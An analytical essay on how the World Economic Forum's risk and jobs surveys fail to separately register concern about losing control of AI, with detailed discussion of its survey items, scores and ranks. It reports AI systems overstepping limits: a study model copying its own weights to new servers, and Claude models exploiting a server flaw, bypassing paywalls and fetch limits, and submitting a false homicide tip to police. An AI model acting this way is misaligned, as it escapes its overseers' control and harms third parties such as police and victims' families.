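# How the World Economic Forum's Global Risks and Future of Jobs Reports Classify the Harms of AI

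## The two reports and the question asked of them

The World Economic Forum is an international non-profit based near Geneva that Klaus Schwab founded in 1971. It is best known for its annual meeting of politicians, executives and academics in Davos, but it also runs surveys and publishes reports. Two of the reports bear directly on AI. The Global Risks Report ranks global dangers, and the Future of Jobs Report estimates how many jobs employers expect to create and cut.

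The World Economic Forum published its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the 21st edition of a yearly series, on 14 January 2026 to help decision-makers balance current crises against longer-term priorities. It covers 33 risks over three periods: 2026, the years to 2028 and the years to 2036. One of these risks, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", is about AI itself. The Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, the fifth edition of a series that comes out about every two years, appeared on 7 January 2025. It projects how many jobs technology and other trends will create and displace by 2030.

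Companies and government-backed bodies both draw on the Forum's work. Alongside its 2026 risks report, the Forum published an article linked to Zurich Insurance on the resilience of critical infrastructure and another linked to the insurance broker Marsh on how businesses can handle technology risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, reproduces data from a Forum survey that asked 409 people in 57 countries how well prepared they thought critical infrastructure was for cyberattacks. The survey was for a sister publication, the Global Cybersecurity Outlook, and not for either report examined here, but it shows how the Forum's opinion data can end up in a document written for ministers.

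With readers like these, it matters whether the surveys distinguish between different worries about AI. Some people expect to lose their work to it, while others fear that humans will lose the ability to correct AI systems or shut them down. A government concerned about job loss might pay for retraining, while one concerned about human control might limit what AI systems are allowed to do. A survey that combines both worries into one number cannot guide either choice.

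### The three surveys

The rankings in the risks report come from the Global Risks Perception Survey, or GRPS. For the 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum surveyed over 1,300 people in business, academia, government, international organisations and civil society between 12 August and 22 September 2025. The survey had four parts. Respondents first judged how severe each risk was likely to be over one, two and ten years, then considered what might follow if a risk came about, which lets the Forum draw links between risks. The other two parts covered governance, meaning which approaches have the most potential to reduce risk, and outlook, meaning how the conditions behind the risks will develop. The Forum defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. Because this definition covers conditions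 as well as events and doesn't limit the cause, it would include a sudden or gradual loss of human control over AI if the damage were large enough. If that danger is missing from the rankings, the cause is the list of risks and its wording, not the definition.

The Executive Opinion Survey (EOS) is larger but narrower. Over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies named the most severe risks to their own country over the next two years. The Forum uses the answers to find regional hot spots that a worldwide average would hide. Executives thinking about one country and two years have less reason to name a danger that crosses borders or takes a decade to develop, so the EOS is less likely to show concern about loss of control than the ten-year part of the GRPS. The written analysis also draws on interviews and workshops that the Forum's staff held with experts from May to November 2025.

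The Future of Jobs Survey goes to employers, not workers. For the 2025 edition, the Forum received 1,043 responses from large companies that together employ more than 14 million people in 22 industry clusters and 55 economies. Between May and September 2024, the companies answered questions about their expectations for 2025 to 2030. All the questions concern work, such as which trends will change a company, which roles will grow or shrink, and which skills staff will need. The payroll firm ADP, the course provider Coursera and the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn supplied further data.

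The respondents behind the jobs figures answered in the middle of 2024, and those behind the 2026 risk rankings answered in the late summer of 2025. Their answers therefore could not reflect anything that AI systems did in 2026.

### Five kinds of harm

Public argument about AI runs several harms together. Five of them need separate names here.

*Misuse* is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of criminals generating content for scams, fraud and blackmail, and people making sexual images of others without their consent.

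*Misinformation* is false or misleading information that spreads among the public. A typical example is a deepfake, an AI-generated recording in which, say, a candidate appears to withdraw from an election she is still running in.

*Displacement* is the loss of jobs or tasks to machines. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has reduced demand for writing and translation on online freelance markets and raised it for skills such as building chatbots. Effects on whole economies are harder to see. Studies they cite from the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment. Several others found that employment has fallen since late 2022 among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations.

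An *accident* is harm that follows when an AI system fails to work as its developer or user intended. Documented cases of unintended deception include a chatbot that cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers and lawyers who filed briefs with precedents that an AI system had invented.

Bengio and colleagues use *loss of control* more strictly than everyday speech does, for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems able to do many kinds of task) come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. For example, a system might copy itself to computers its developers cannot reach and keep running when they try to shut it down. No such event has occurred outside experiments. In at least one laboratory study, though, a model that had the opportunity copied what the researchers had presented to it as its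 own code and weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) to new servers.

Misuse, accident and loss of control describe how a harm comes about, while misinformation and displacement describe the harm itself, so a single event can have two names. A false story about a bank is misinformation, but it is also misuse if a fraudster ordered it, or an accident if a faulty chatbot made it up. A survey that offers "misinformation" as an answer covers both cases, and its results cannot show which one respondents had in mind.

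### Sudden and gradual loss of control

The scenarios that Bengio and colleagues describe would require three things. AI systems would need capabilities that let them undermine human control, such as hiding their behaviour from the people and programs that monitor them. They would also need a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, either because someone directs them to or because training has left them with goals that conflict with what people intend. And people would have to deploy them with enough access and permissions to do damage, such as control over cloud computing or financial transactions. Experts disagree widely on how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time.

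That account covers what specialists call *active* loss of control, in which the systems themselves defeat oversight. It could happen quickly. Bengio and colleagues distinguish it from *passive* loss of control, in which people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions, that human control weakens without any system resisting. For example, a tax authority might hand its assessments to AI over ten years and let the staff who could do the work retire. Control would weaken gradually, and by the end officials might be unable to take the work back.

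Active loss of control is not always sudden, however. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, judges that loss of control in general is most likely to emerge gradually, as models exert influence across social, economic and decision-making domains. If this is right, surveys may have trouble detecting it. Respondents can imagine and rate a sudden loss, but a gradual one may look like successful adoption from inside a company, and an employer answering a questionnaire about technology could report it as good news.

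Researchers also disagree about what the term covers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that some definitions include failures that happen in current systems, while others apply only to highly advanced or even superintelligent AI. Its own scheme has three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The grades are useful because they help readers classify the small failures that do occur.

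### A small failure of control

On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four groups of cases involving its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around a restriction to reach data that the owner had placed behind a fee or an access token. It used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

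In the best-documented case, an Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip through a police web form. Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it landed on a page where a police department invited tips about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but did not ban filling in forms. The Philadelphia police marked the tip as spam and did not pass it on to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting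 it "unacceptable" and said that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The false tip and the restricted data are slightly different kinds of failure. The false tip is close to an ordinary accident, because the developers left a gap in their instructions and the model acted within it. With the restricted data, the model found a way around a barrier someone had put in place, so the barrier no longer controlled it. That is nearer to what people fear when they talk about control.

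Even so, the October cases fall well short of full loss of control. Once Anthropic knew of them, it was able to switch off live internet access at once for all its internal evaluations, until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Anthropic called the real-world impact "minimal" and rated the cases as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Even in those incidents, Anthropic found, the models kept to the exercises they had been given, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to conceal evidence. In all of this, Anthropic was judging its own product. The independent account is from the police department, which complained that it had received the tip in July and got no explanation until about two months later. The incident did very little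 harm, but it is evidence that a system can get past a restriction and that its developer may take weeks to notice.

### When a survey registers a harm

Suppose news of this sort made many people more afraid of losing control over AI and changed none of their other views. Could a reader of the next Forum report tell? A survey or other instrument *registers* a harm if a change in respondents' concern about that harm alone would be identifiable in a published result.

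An example without AI makes the conditions clearer. Suppose 1,000 people rate a list of dangers from 1 to 7 each year, and the only medical item is "illness". If 200 of them become more afraid of malaria and raise their rating for illness by one point, the average rises by 0.2. Nobody could tell from the average that malaria was the reason, because 200 people with a new fear of influenza would have produced the same rise. If another 200 had meanwhile stopped worrying about influenza and lowered their ratings by a point, the average would not have changed. The survey covers malaria as an illness but does not register changes in the fear of malaria specifically.

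The same survey would register it if "malaria" were an item of its own. So would a survey with an open question, provided that the organisers counted and published how many people wrote the word. Publication matters because readers can't use unpublished answers, however detailed.

Harder cases lie in between. If the rating for illness rose only in countries where malaria is common, an analyst might reasonably guess that malaria was the reason. But the guess would rest on what the analyst already knew about malaria, and a bad dengue season in the same countries could produce the same pattern. Similarly, a paragraph about malaria beneath the rating for illness would tell readers what its author thinks, but not whether the respondents had malaria in mind. Respondents may also be terrified of malaria even if the published figures don't register it.

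## How the risk list defines AI harm

The World Economic Forum chooses the 33 risks in the GRPS in advance. Respondents may write in one they think is missing, but the ranking includes only the 33. What the survey can show about AI therefore depends mostly on the wording of one item, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" (the AI item), and on what the other 32 cover.

### The wording of the AI item

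The World Economic Forum's general definition of a global risk is broad enough to include loss of control over AI, but each item on its list also has a narrower definition. *The Global Risks Report 2026* defines the AI item as the harm, deliberate or not, that progress in AI (generative AI included) and similar technology does to any of four things: individuals, businesses, ecosystems and economies.

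The definition covers negative consequences that are "intended or unintended". Intended ones are misuse, and unintended ones could include accidents and loss of control. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and damaged businesses, for example, the damage would fall within the definition because the developers did not intend it. A respondent can therefore give the AI item a high score because they fear loss of control, fraud or faulty medical chatbots.

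Examples would have helped respondents see what the AI item covers. Of the Forum's 33 definitions, 21 give examples after the phrase "Includes, but is not limited to", and three more list possible causes in the same open-ended way. The definition of non-weather-related natural disasters, for instance, includes asteroid strikes, which few people would think of unprompted. The AI item is one of the nine with no such list. Several of the others describe something familiar, such as debt, inflation or a recession, and need no examples. People have a less settled idea of the adverse outcomes of AI, so respondents have to think of their own examples, which are likely to be the ones they have read about most.

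The four things that can suffer harm under the definition do not include governments, courts or other institutions, or people's authority over them. If a tax authority gradually handed its work to AI, its assessments could become faster and more accurate. No business would lose money, and the economy might even gain, but the officials would have lost control. A respondent could count this as harm to individuals, because citizens would lose some of their say over how the state taxes them, but that stretches the wording. A sudden loss of control that shut down banks would fit easily. The definition therefore suits active loss of control better than passive loss.

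The Forum names political harms in other items on the list. Its definition of societal polarization mentions "gridlocks in decision-making", and its definition of cyber insecurity covers attempts to interfere with government operations. The Forum could have included something similar in the AI item.

A gradual loss of control might also fall outside the list. The World Economic Forum separates risks from what it calls structural forces, which are long-term shifts that affect how risks spread. Respondents don't score these forces. One of the four is technological acceleration, which the Forum says could "blur boundaries between technology and humanity" and create new and unpredictable risks. A slow transfer of decisions from people to machines looks more like a long-term shift than an event, so a respondent who thinks in the Forum's categories might leave it out of the score.

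### How AI got an item of its own

The wording predates the separate item for AI. The 2023 Global Risks Report instead listed "Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", which it defined in terms of negative consequences, intended or not, for the same four groups: individuals, businesses, ecosystems and economies. AI was one of six examples, along with brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geo-engineering, quantum computing and the metaverse. The Forum collected the answers in September and early October 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents who were worried about AI could only score it together with the other five technologies.

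The frontier technology item wasn't new in 2023 either. The World Economic Forum's notes to its *Global Risks Perception Survey 2022-2023* list only two additions, the cost-of-living crisis and misinformation, and say that the Forum split an item on climate action into two. Some version of the technology item must therefore have been on the previous year's list, though its wording may have been different because the Forum also revised names and definitions for the 2022-2023 survey.

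AI got its own item a year later. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), the Forum "split out" AI from the frontier technologies in its survey of September and October 2023. It kept the old definition but replaced "technological advances" with AI, so a list of victims written for a mixed group of technologies now applied to AI alone. This explains some of the definition's oddities, such as the central place of "ecosystems", which are an obvious thing to protect from geo-engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) but a less obvious one to protect from AI. The 2026 definition of the AI item is identical to the 2024 one.

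In the 2023 revision, the Forum also added seven risks, including censorship and surveillance, and removed risks that describe a failure of governance, such as the ineffectiveness of multilateral institutions. It wanted the list to focus on "the core risk itself" and leave out weaknesses that arise when people act badly or fail to act. This principle makes it harder to add some versions of loss of control. An item called "Failure to keep AI under human control" would resemble the items the Forum removed, but the principle would not rule out an item that describes the outcome, such as "AI systems operating outside human control".

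For climate, the Forum separated an immediate danger from a slower and possibly permanent one. It made "Extreme weather events" its own item and added "Critical change to Earth systems", which covers long-term changes that may be irreversible and self-reinforcing, such as collapsing ice sheets. In the 2026 ranking, respondents put extreme weather 4th and critical change 24th over two years, but 1st and 3rd over ten years, so they expect the slower danger to catch up. The list doesn't divide AI harms this way. Harms that are already common, such as deepfakes, share one item and one score with harms that might be irreversible.

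Adding items to the list makes it harder to compare results from year to year, as the Forum wants to do, and fewer people finish long surveys. The 2026 edition used 1,302 responses, but only 1,105 respondents scored the severity of any risk and only 738 answered the question about remedies. A separate item for each AI harm would lengthen the survey and probably reduce these numbers further. But one extra item for loss of control would add little length, and the list has varied between 32 and 34 items since the 2023 edition.

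The Forum has once named a specific AI harm. Its 2023 survey asked which risks were most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, and used a separate set of 20 options for this question. Only one option mentioned AI, "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", so respondents could not use the question to register concern about other AI harms, such as loss of control.

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) kept the AI item but dropped the 2024 list's separate item on concentrated technological power. The 2025 list has "Concentration of strategic resources and technologies", which combines technology with materials such as minerals. The only change to the list that the Forum reports for 2026 is renaming "Cyber espionage and warfare" to "Cyber insecurity".

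### Eight harms and the items that fit them

A respondent thinking of a particular AI harm can always choose the AI item, but often another item also fits. The table lists eight harms that people commonly attribute to AI and, for each, the other items in the 2026 list that a respondent could choose, with a few words from the Forum's definitions.

| AI harm | Other items that fit | Words from the definitions |
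|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Misinformation and disinformation; Online harms | "manipulated and fabricated content"; "online harassment" |
| Job loss | Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | "displacement due to automation" |
| AI-aided hacking | Cyber insecurity | "ransomware, data theft and online fraud" |
| Surveillance | Censorship and surveillance | "pervasive observation of a place or person" |
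| Autonomous weapons | State-based armed conflict | "use of force between states" |
| AI-aided bioweapons | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards; Infectious diseases | "intentional or accidental release"; "man-made pathogens" |
| Concentrated ownership of AI | Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | "a small number of individuals, businesses or states" |
| Loss of control | None | None |

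Of these harms, job loss fits the list best, because the Forum names automation as a cause of displacement. Autonomous weapons fit only loosely under armed conflict, which is defined to cover wars, coups and terrorism but not the means of fighting. That definition includes a war in which such weapons kill people, but not the worry that armies will hand over decisions about killing to machines. Still, a respondent who fears what autonomous weapons might do can express most of that fear by giving armed conflict a high score.

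The risk list has no item for loss of control, although a few items come close. In the cases that Anthropic reported in October 2026, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and a respondent might place a worse version of that under cyber insecurity. But the Forum defines cyber insecurity as a weakness that "cybercriminal or malicious actors" can exploit, which most people would take to mean humans. The item on concentration concerns power in the hands of individuals, businesses or states, and an AI system is none of these. If an AI system outside human control shut down a power grid, "Disruptions to critical infrastructure" would cover the blackout, just as it would cover one caused by a storm.

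The item on unemployment also covers stagnating wages, the erosion of workers' rights and job losses from the green transition, so a rise in its score would not show whether AI was the reason. The list therefore has no separate score for concern about job loss from AI, just as it has none for concern about loss of control. It does have scores for concern about unemployment, surveillance and false information, whatever their cause, but none for the fear that people will lose control, whether because of AI or anything else.

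The list for business leaders, used in the Forum's Executive Opinion Survey, has the same gap. It contains 34 national risks, one of which is "Adverse outcomes of artificial intelligence technologies". This list divides cyber danger more finely, with separate items for cyber insecurity and cyber warfare, but it does not divide AI.

### Leftover category or catch-all

Seven of the eight harms are also covered by another item, so respondents might treat the AI item in either of two ways. They might use it as a *leftover category*, scoring deepfakes under misinformation and job loss under unemployment, and keeping the AI item for whatever remains. Loss of control would then account for much of the score, along with ordinary accidents and perhaps people's growing dependence on AI. Or they might use it as a *catch-all* for everything they fear from AI, including harms they have already scored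 elsewhere, which would make loss of control one worry among many.

A single harm can affect a respondent's answer much more if she uses the item as a leftover category than if she uses it as a catch-all. For example, a respondent might average the harms that come to mind and round to a whole number on the survey's scale from 1 to 7. She rates accidents and dependence on AI at 5 each and loss of control at 3. If she uses the item as a leftover category for these three, her average is 4.3 and she answers 4. If alarming news then leads her to raise loss of control to 7, her average becomes 5.7 and she answers 6. If she instead uses the item as a catch-all for all eight harms in the table and rates each of the other seven at 5, the same change raises her average from 4.75 to 5.25, and she answers 5 both times.

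A respondent may score the item by the worst harm she can think of instead of averaging. Her score would then rise from 5 to 7 in both cases, but the published average would still not show why.

Respondents ranked the AI item only 30th over two years. The World Economic Forum takes this to mean that they see the risks as distant or "as a segment of other more current risks", such as armed conflict and misinformation. The second explanation is close to the leftover reading. If respondents think the dangers are far off, the low rank is a judgement about AI, but if they scored the dangers under other items, it is partly a result of how the list divides risks. The Forum does not choose between these explanations, and the ranks alone cannot show which is right.

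The ten-year ranking suggests that respondents use the AI item as a catch-all. The item climbs to 5th over ten years, which the World Economic Forum attributes to anxiety about "labour markets, societies and security". Unemployment has its own item, which ranks 13th over two years and 14th over ten. If respondents who feared job loss from AI had recorded it there, one might expect that item to climb as well, so it is at least plausible that they recorded it under AI. The ranks don't prove this, because an item's rank also depends on how the other risks move, and respondents can come to see a risk as more severe without it gaining a place.

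Better evidence comes from the 2023 survey. That year the Forum asked anyone who gave a risk the top score of 7 a follow-up question about what concerned them most. In its AI chapter, the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) lists the main concerns that respondents named:

- the possibility that someone achieves artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could learn any task a human or animal can do
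- misinformation and disinformation
- job loss and displacement
- criminal use and cyberattacks
- bias and discrimination
- use in critical decisions by organisations and states
- use in weapons and warfare

Five of these seven concerns also fall under another item on the list. Misinformation, jobs, cybercrime and war have obvious matches, and bias comes under "Erosion of human rights and/or civic freedoms", where the Forum names non-discrimination among the rights at stake. Respondents had still placed them all under AI, using the AI item as a catch-all.

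The remaining two, artificial general intelligence and the use of AI in critical decisions, come closest to loss of control but are not quite the same thing. Artificial general intelligence is a capability, and a respondent might fear it because it would put people out of work. Using AI in critical decisions might worry someone because the decisions would be biased, or because no human would be able to overrule them. The Forum gives no counts for any of the seven, so readers cannot tell whether ten respondents named artificial general intelligence or several hundred. Its methodology for 2026 also omits the follow-up question.

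The catch-all therefore looks like the better description, at least for the ten-year scores, though respondents surely differ. If so, the ranking is weaker evidence of concern about loss of control.

### The map of consequences

The Forum uses the same 33 risks to study how one risk leads to another. Each respondent sees ten randomly chosen risks and, for each one, selects up to five others that it is likely to trigger. The Forum draws the results as a map in which points are risks and lines are the links respondents identified. It leaves out any link that fewer than 25% of respondents named.

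In 2026, 934 people answered at least part of this question. If each of them saw ten of the 33 risks, about 283 saw the AI item. The map would then show a link from AI to another risk if about 71 of them named it, assuming that the Forum applies its 25% threshold to those who saw the item. If the threshold applied to all 934, a link would need 234 people, more than four-fifths of those who could have named it, and few links would appear.

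The map for AI in the 2026 edition connects the item to thirteen other risks:

- *technological:* misinformation and disinformation, cyber insecurity, online harms, censorship and surveillance, and adverse outcomes of frontier technologies
- *societal:* unemployment, inequality, societal polarization and the erosion of human rights
- *economic:* crime, disruptions to critical infrastructure and disruptions to supply chains
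- *geopolitical:* geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals

The Forum names misinformation and cyber insecurity as two of the risks most closely associated with AI. Armed conflict and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons do not appear among them, although the Forum discusses military AI at length in the same chapter. Some respondents may have linked these risks to AI, but too few did for the Forum to draw the connection.

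The item on concentrated resources and technologies also has no link to AI on the 2026 map, and changes to the list may be part of the reason. In 2024, concentrated technological power still had its own item, and it was one of only two risks that respondents identified as drivers of adverse AI outcomes. The other was cyber insecurity. By 2026 the Forum had combined technological power with minerals and other resources. Opinions may have changed between the surveys, but the broader wording could also have made respondents less likely to connect the item with AI, since someone who sees "strategic resources" may well think of rare earths before AI companies.

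This map cannot show loss of control as a consequence of another risk, because respondents can tick only one general AI item. Suppose one respondent believes that rivalry between states will push companies to release AI systems before anyone knows how to control them, while another expects rival states to flood each other with deepfakes. If geoeconomic confrontation is among the ten risks each is shown, both can tick the same AI item, and their answers are counted together. In 2026, according to the World Economic Forum, the five risks that respondents thought geoeconomic confrontation would affect most over two years were supply chains, concentrated resources, shortages of natural resources, an economic downturn and armed conflict. Even if AI had been among them, readers would not have known which AI harm respondents expected.

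Some causes of loss of control fall under the AI item itself. Companies might use AI agents to build better AI agents until their engineers no longer understand the systems, or criminals might steal a model and release a version that nobody can withdraw. In both cases one adverse outcome of AI leads to another, which a map that only connects different items cannot show.

The survey captures loss of control slightly better when it treats AI as a cause, since a respondent who has it in mind can select the consequences she expects. But the Forum draws a line on its map only if enough respondents select the same consequence. For example, 60 of the 283 people who see the AI item might be thinking of loss of control, and all 60 might select armed conflict because they expect an uncontrolled system to start a war. If the other 223 are thinking of job loss and deepfakes and none of them selects it,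 the total is 21%. That is below the threshold, so the Forum draws no line from AI to armed conflict, and a reader of the map cannot tell that the 60 agreed.

### The choice of remedies

In the last question that bears on the AI item, the Forum asks respondents which approaches have the most potential to reduce or prepare for each risk they rate 6 or 7 over ten years. They can choose up to three of nine: financial instruments, national and local regulations, treaties among small groups of countries, global treaties, development assistance, corporate strategies, research and development, public awareness and education, and cooperation among many kinds of organisation.

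Only respondents who give a risk a high score answer the question about how to address it, so the results for AI describe the views of those most worried about it. In the 2024 edition, 58% of them chose public awareness and education, more than any other approach. The World Economic Forum reported that respondents also emphasised national and local regulations and saw a role for global treaties. In 2026 the Forum ended its AI chapter with a chart of the top risks that respondents would address through public awareness and education, which it called central to rebuilding trust in an economy that AI has transformed. An appendix breaks down the answers for each risk by approach.

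The preference for education is further evidence that respondents use the AI item as a catch-all. Education can teach people to recognise deepfakes and help workers whose jobs are changing, but it does much less about a system that its own developers cannot shut down. It could help indirectly if better-informed voters demanded stricter rules, and some respondents may have reasoned this way. But if most of those who gave AI a high score had been thinking mainly of loss of control, research, regulation or treaties would probably have come first.

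The other approaches are too broad to show much about what respondents had in mind. Research and development includes new technologies and early-warning systems, so it could mean work on keeping AI systems under control or on a better deepfake detector. National regulation could mean banning certain systems or labeling synthetic images. A respondent who wanted governments to halt development of some kinds of AI would have to choose regulation or a treaty, and so would one who wanted only modest privacy rules.

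In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave AI a 7 over ten years could name their particular concerns and choose remedies. The Forum could have compared the remedies chosen by those who named artificial general intelligence with the choices of those who named misinformation, but the AI chapter of the 2024 edition gives a single set of percentages for the whole group.

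## How answers become a rank

The World Economic Forum ranks the AI item in two ways. In one, respondents score the severity of every risk on the list over two years and ten years, and the Forum averages the scores. In the other, they pick the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in the current year, and the Forum counts the picks.

### From 1,564 responses to an average

For the 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum received 1,564 responses and used 1,302 of them. It kept only responses from people who answered at least one question that wasn't about themselves and spent at least two minutes on the survey. It also removed repeat submissions, identified by browser cookies, and partial responses whose IP address and personal details matched those of a completed one.

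The two-minute minimum removes only the most careless answers. The severity question alone asks for 66 scores, two for each of the 33 risks, one over two years and one over ten. Someone who filled in all 66 in two minutes would spend less than two seconds on each. Many people also stopped early, and 197 of the 1,302 scored no risks, so they did not affect the severity rankings. The Forum counts a person among the other 1,105 even if she scored only one risk, and its method notes give no separate count for the AI item.

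The Forum asks respondents to estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Severity means the impact on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide. The Forum averages the scores for each risk and period, giving equal weight to everyone who gave a score. It then ranks the 33 risks in each period from highest to lowest average.

For the current-year question, respondents choose the one risk they think is "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale" in 2026, and the Forum ranks the risks by how many respondents chose each one. If every respondent thought a trade war was the most likely crisis and AI the second most likely, AI would get 0%.

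### The AI item's scores and ranks

Respondents gave the AI item an average score of 3.50 over a two-year horizon, which ranked it 30th, and 5.28 over a ten-year horizon, which ranked it 5th. This climb of 25 places is the largest of any risk. But biodiversity loss climbs 24 places, from 26th to 2nd, and the World Economic Forum notes that its score worsens the most.

Respondents expect almost every risk to get worse over the decade, and geoeconomic confrontation is the only one whose average score falls. AI's score rises by 1.78 points, an unusually large increase compared with 0.22 for economic downturn and 0.47 for societal polarization.

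The World Economic Forum also published the distribution of scores for AI. The percentages are rounded, so they don't add up to exactly 100.

| Score | Over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% |
| 2 to 4 | 69% | 26% |
| 5 or 6 | 20% | 45% |
| 7 | 4% | 28% |

Over the two-year horizon, three-quarters of respondents scored AI at 4 or below, so its low rank is not only a result of strong competition from other risks. Over ten years, about half scored it 6 or 7 and relatively few gave it the lowest scores, so respondents don't seem to be split into an alarmed group and an unconcerned one.

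On the current-year question, 4% of respondents, or roughly 50 people, picked AI. That was enough for 8th place because votes were thinly spread below the leaders, geoeconomic confrontation (18%) and armed conflict (14%).

AI has had its own item in three editions, and its severity ranks have barely moved.

| Edition | Survey dates | Two-year rank | Ten-year rank | Current-year question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
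| 2024 | September to October 2023 | 29th of 34 | 6th of 34 | AI item not offered |
| 2025 | September to October 2024 | 31st of 33 | 6th of 33 | Outside the top ten |
| 2026 | August to September 2025 | 30th of 33 | 5th of 33 | 8th, with 4% |

Answers to the current-year question are hard to compare across editions. For the 2024 edition, respondents could pick up to five risks, and 53% picked AI-generated misinformation, according to the World Economic Forum. A year later, the Forum let respondents pick only one risk, from the main list. The gap between 53% and 4% is mostly due to that change and to the 4% being for AI as a whole rather than AI-generated misinformation.

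Concern about the long-term risks of technology predates the AI item. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) shows that "Adverse tech advances" ranked 8th over ten years in the 2022 edition, before ChatGPT existed.

The AI item's rank can also change when nobody has changed their mind about AI. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, it slipped from 29th to 31st in the two-year ranking. Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards climbed from 31st to 23rd, passing AI and accounting for one of the two places it lost. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) responded to the slip by warning against complacency, given how fast AI was changing.

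### How the Forum explains the ranks

Respondents may have ranked AI low over two years because they see its dangers as distant or because they scored them under other risks. Another question in the same survey gives some support to the first explanation. The Forum asked about the outlook for the world in five areas, and 32% of respondents expected a calm or stable two years for technology, which the Forum described as relatively positive. Close to two-thirds expected a turbulent or stormy two years for geopolitics. Over ten years, the share expecting calm or stability in technology fell to 18%. If respondents had thought AI was already doing serious harm but recorded it under other risks, they might have been gloomier about technology in the short term. This evidence is indirect, because the question covers all technology and doesn't mention AI.

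The Forum has changed its explanation of AI's high ten-year rank. In the 2024 edition, AI ranked 29th over two years and 6th over ten, and the Forum wrote that this probably reflected the "possible systemic or even existential nature" of the risks as AI spread through economic, social and political systems. For 2026 it pointed instead to labour markets, societies and security. The ranks are almost the same, but the first explanation suggests that respondents feared something close to loss of control, while the second suggests they were thinking mainly of jobs and war. Respondents' concerns may have shifted in those two years, but the averages can't show whether they did, because either set of concerns could produce them.

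### Different fears with the same average

Two panels with quite different fears can give AI the same average score. For example, everyone on a panel of ten might expect AI to destroy many jobs and score it 5, with nobody worried about losing control over it. On another panel of ten, five people might be very worried about losing control and score AI 7, while the other five see little danger and score it 3. Both panels average 5, so AI would have the same rank in both if the panels gave every other risk the same scores.

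A reader could tell these two panels apart by the spread of scores, which the Forum publishes for AI and a few other risks. On a third panel, five people might fear deepfakes and score AI 7, while five see little danger and score it 3. Every number the Forum publishes would be the same for this panel as for the one divided over loss of control, so a reader would need to know the respondents' reasons to tell them apart.

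Risks with similar averages can have different spreads of scores. Over the ten-year horizon, AI averages 5.28 and societal polarization 5.12, but 28% of respondents gave AI the top score, compared with about 20% for polarization. AI also got slightly more scores of 3 or below, 16% against 13%. Opinion about AI is thus a little more divided. The respondents who gave AI the top score probably include people who fear loss of control and people who expect mass unemployment or AI-driven wars.

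### How far a change of mind moves a rank

If a tenth of the 1,105 people who scored severity, about 110, became alarmed about loss of control and raised their score for AI from 4 to 7, the average would rise by a tenth of three points, or 0.3. That looks minor on a seven-point scale.

If one respondent in ten changed their mind, the AI item would rise at least eight places in the two-year ranking, because the averages are close together. Its average would go from 3.50 to 3.80. That would put it above disruptions to critical infrastructure, which ranked 22nd with 3.69, but below economic downturn, which ranked 11th with 4.09. AI would therefore rank somewhere between 12th and 22nd, or about 19th if the averages in between are evenly spaced.

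The reverse can happen on the ten-year list. If a tenth of respondents lowered their score for AI from 7 to 4, its average would fall from 5.28 to 4.98. AI would then drop from 5th place to 9th or lower, behind societal polarization, which is now 9th with 5.12.

So a minority's views can change the rank, and a growing fear of losing control over AI could well do so. But as in the malaria example, readers couldn't tell that this fear was the cause, because 110 people who had read about a wave of deepfake fraud could produce the same jump to 19th.

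Small changes in rank also mean almost nothing because the averages are so close. On the two-year list, 0.19 points separate 22nd place from 30th, or about 0.02 points per place, so the AI item would gain a place if 26 people each added one point. With about 1,100 people and scores as widely spread as those for AI, a second random panel from the same population would typically give an average about 0.05 points higher or lower, which is more than enough to change the item's rank by a place. Its move from 31st to 30th between the 2025 and 2026 editions is therefore no evidence of rising concern. Its position near the bottom of the two-year list and near the top of the ten-year list is much more robust, since the two averages are 1.78 points apart.

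### The top of the scale

Someone who believes that AI beyond human control could kill everyone can rate that risk no higher than 7. Someone who expects a global depression can also give economic downturn a 7, and the Forum counts the two scores equally. About 8% of respondents gave economic downturn a 7 for the ten-year period.

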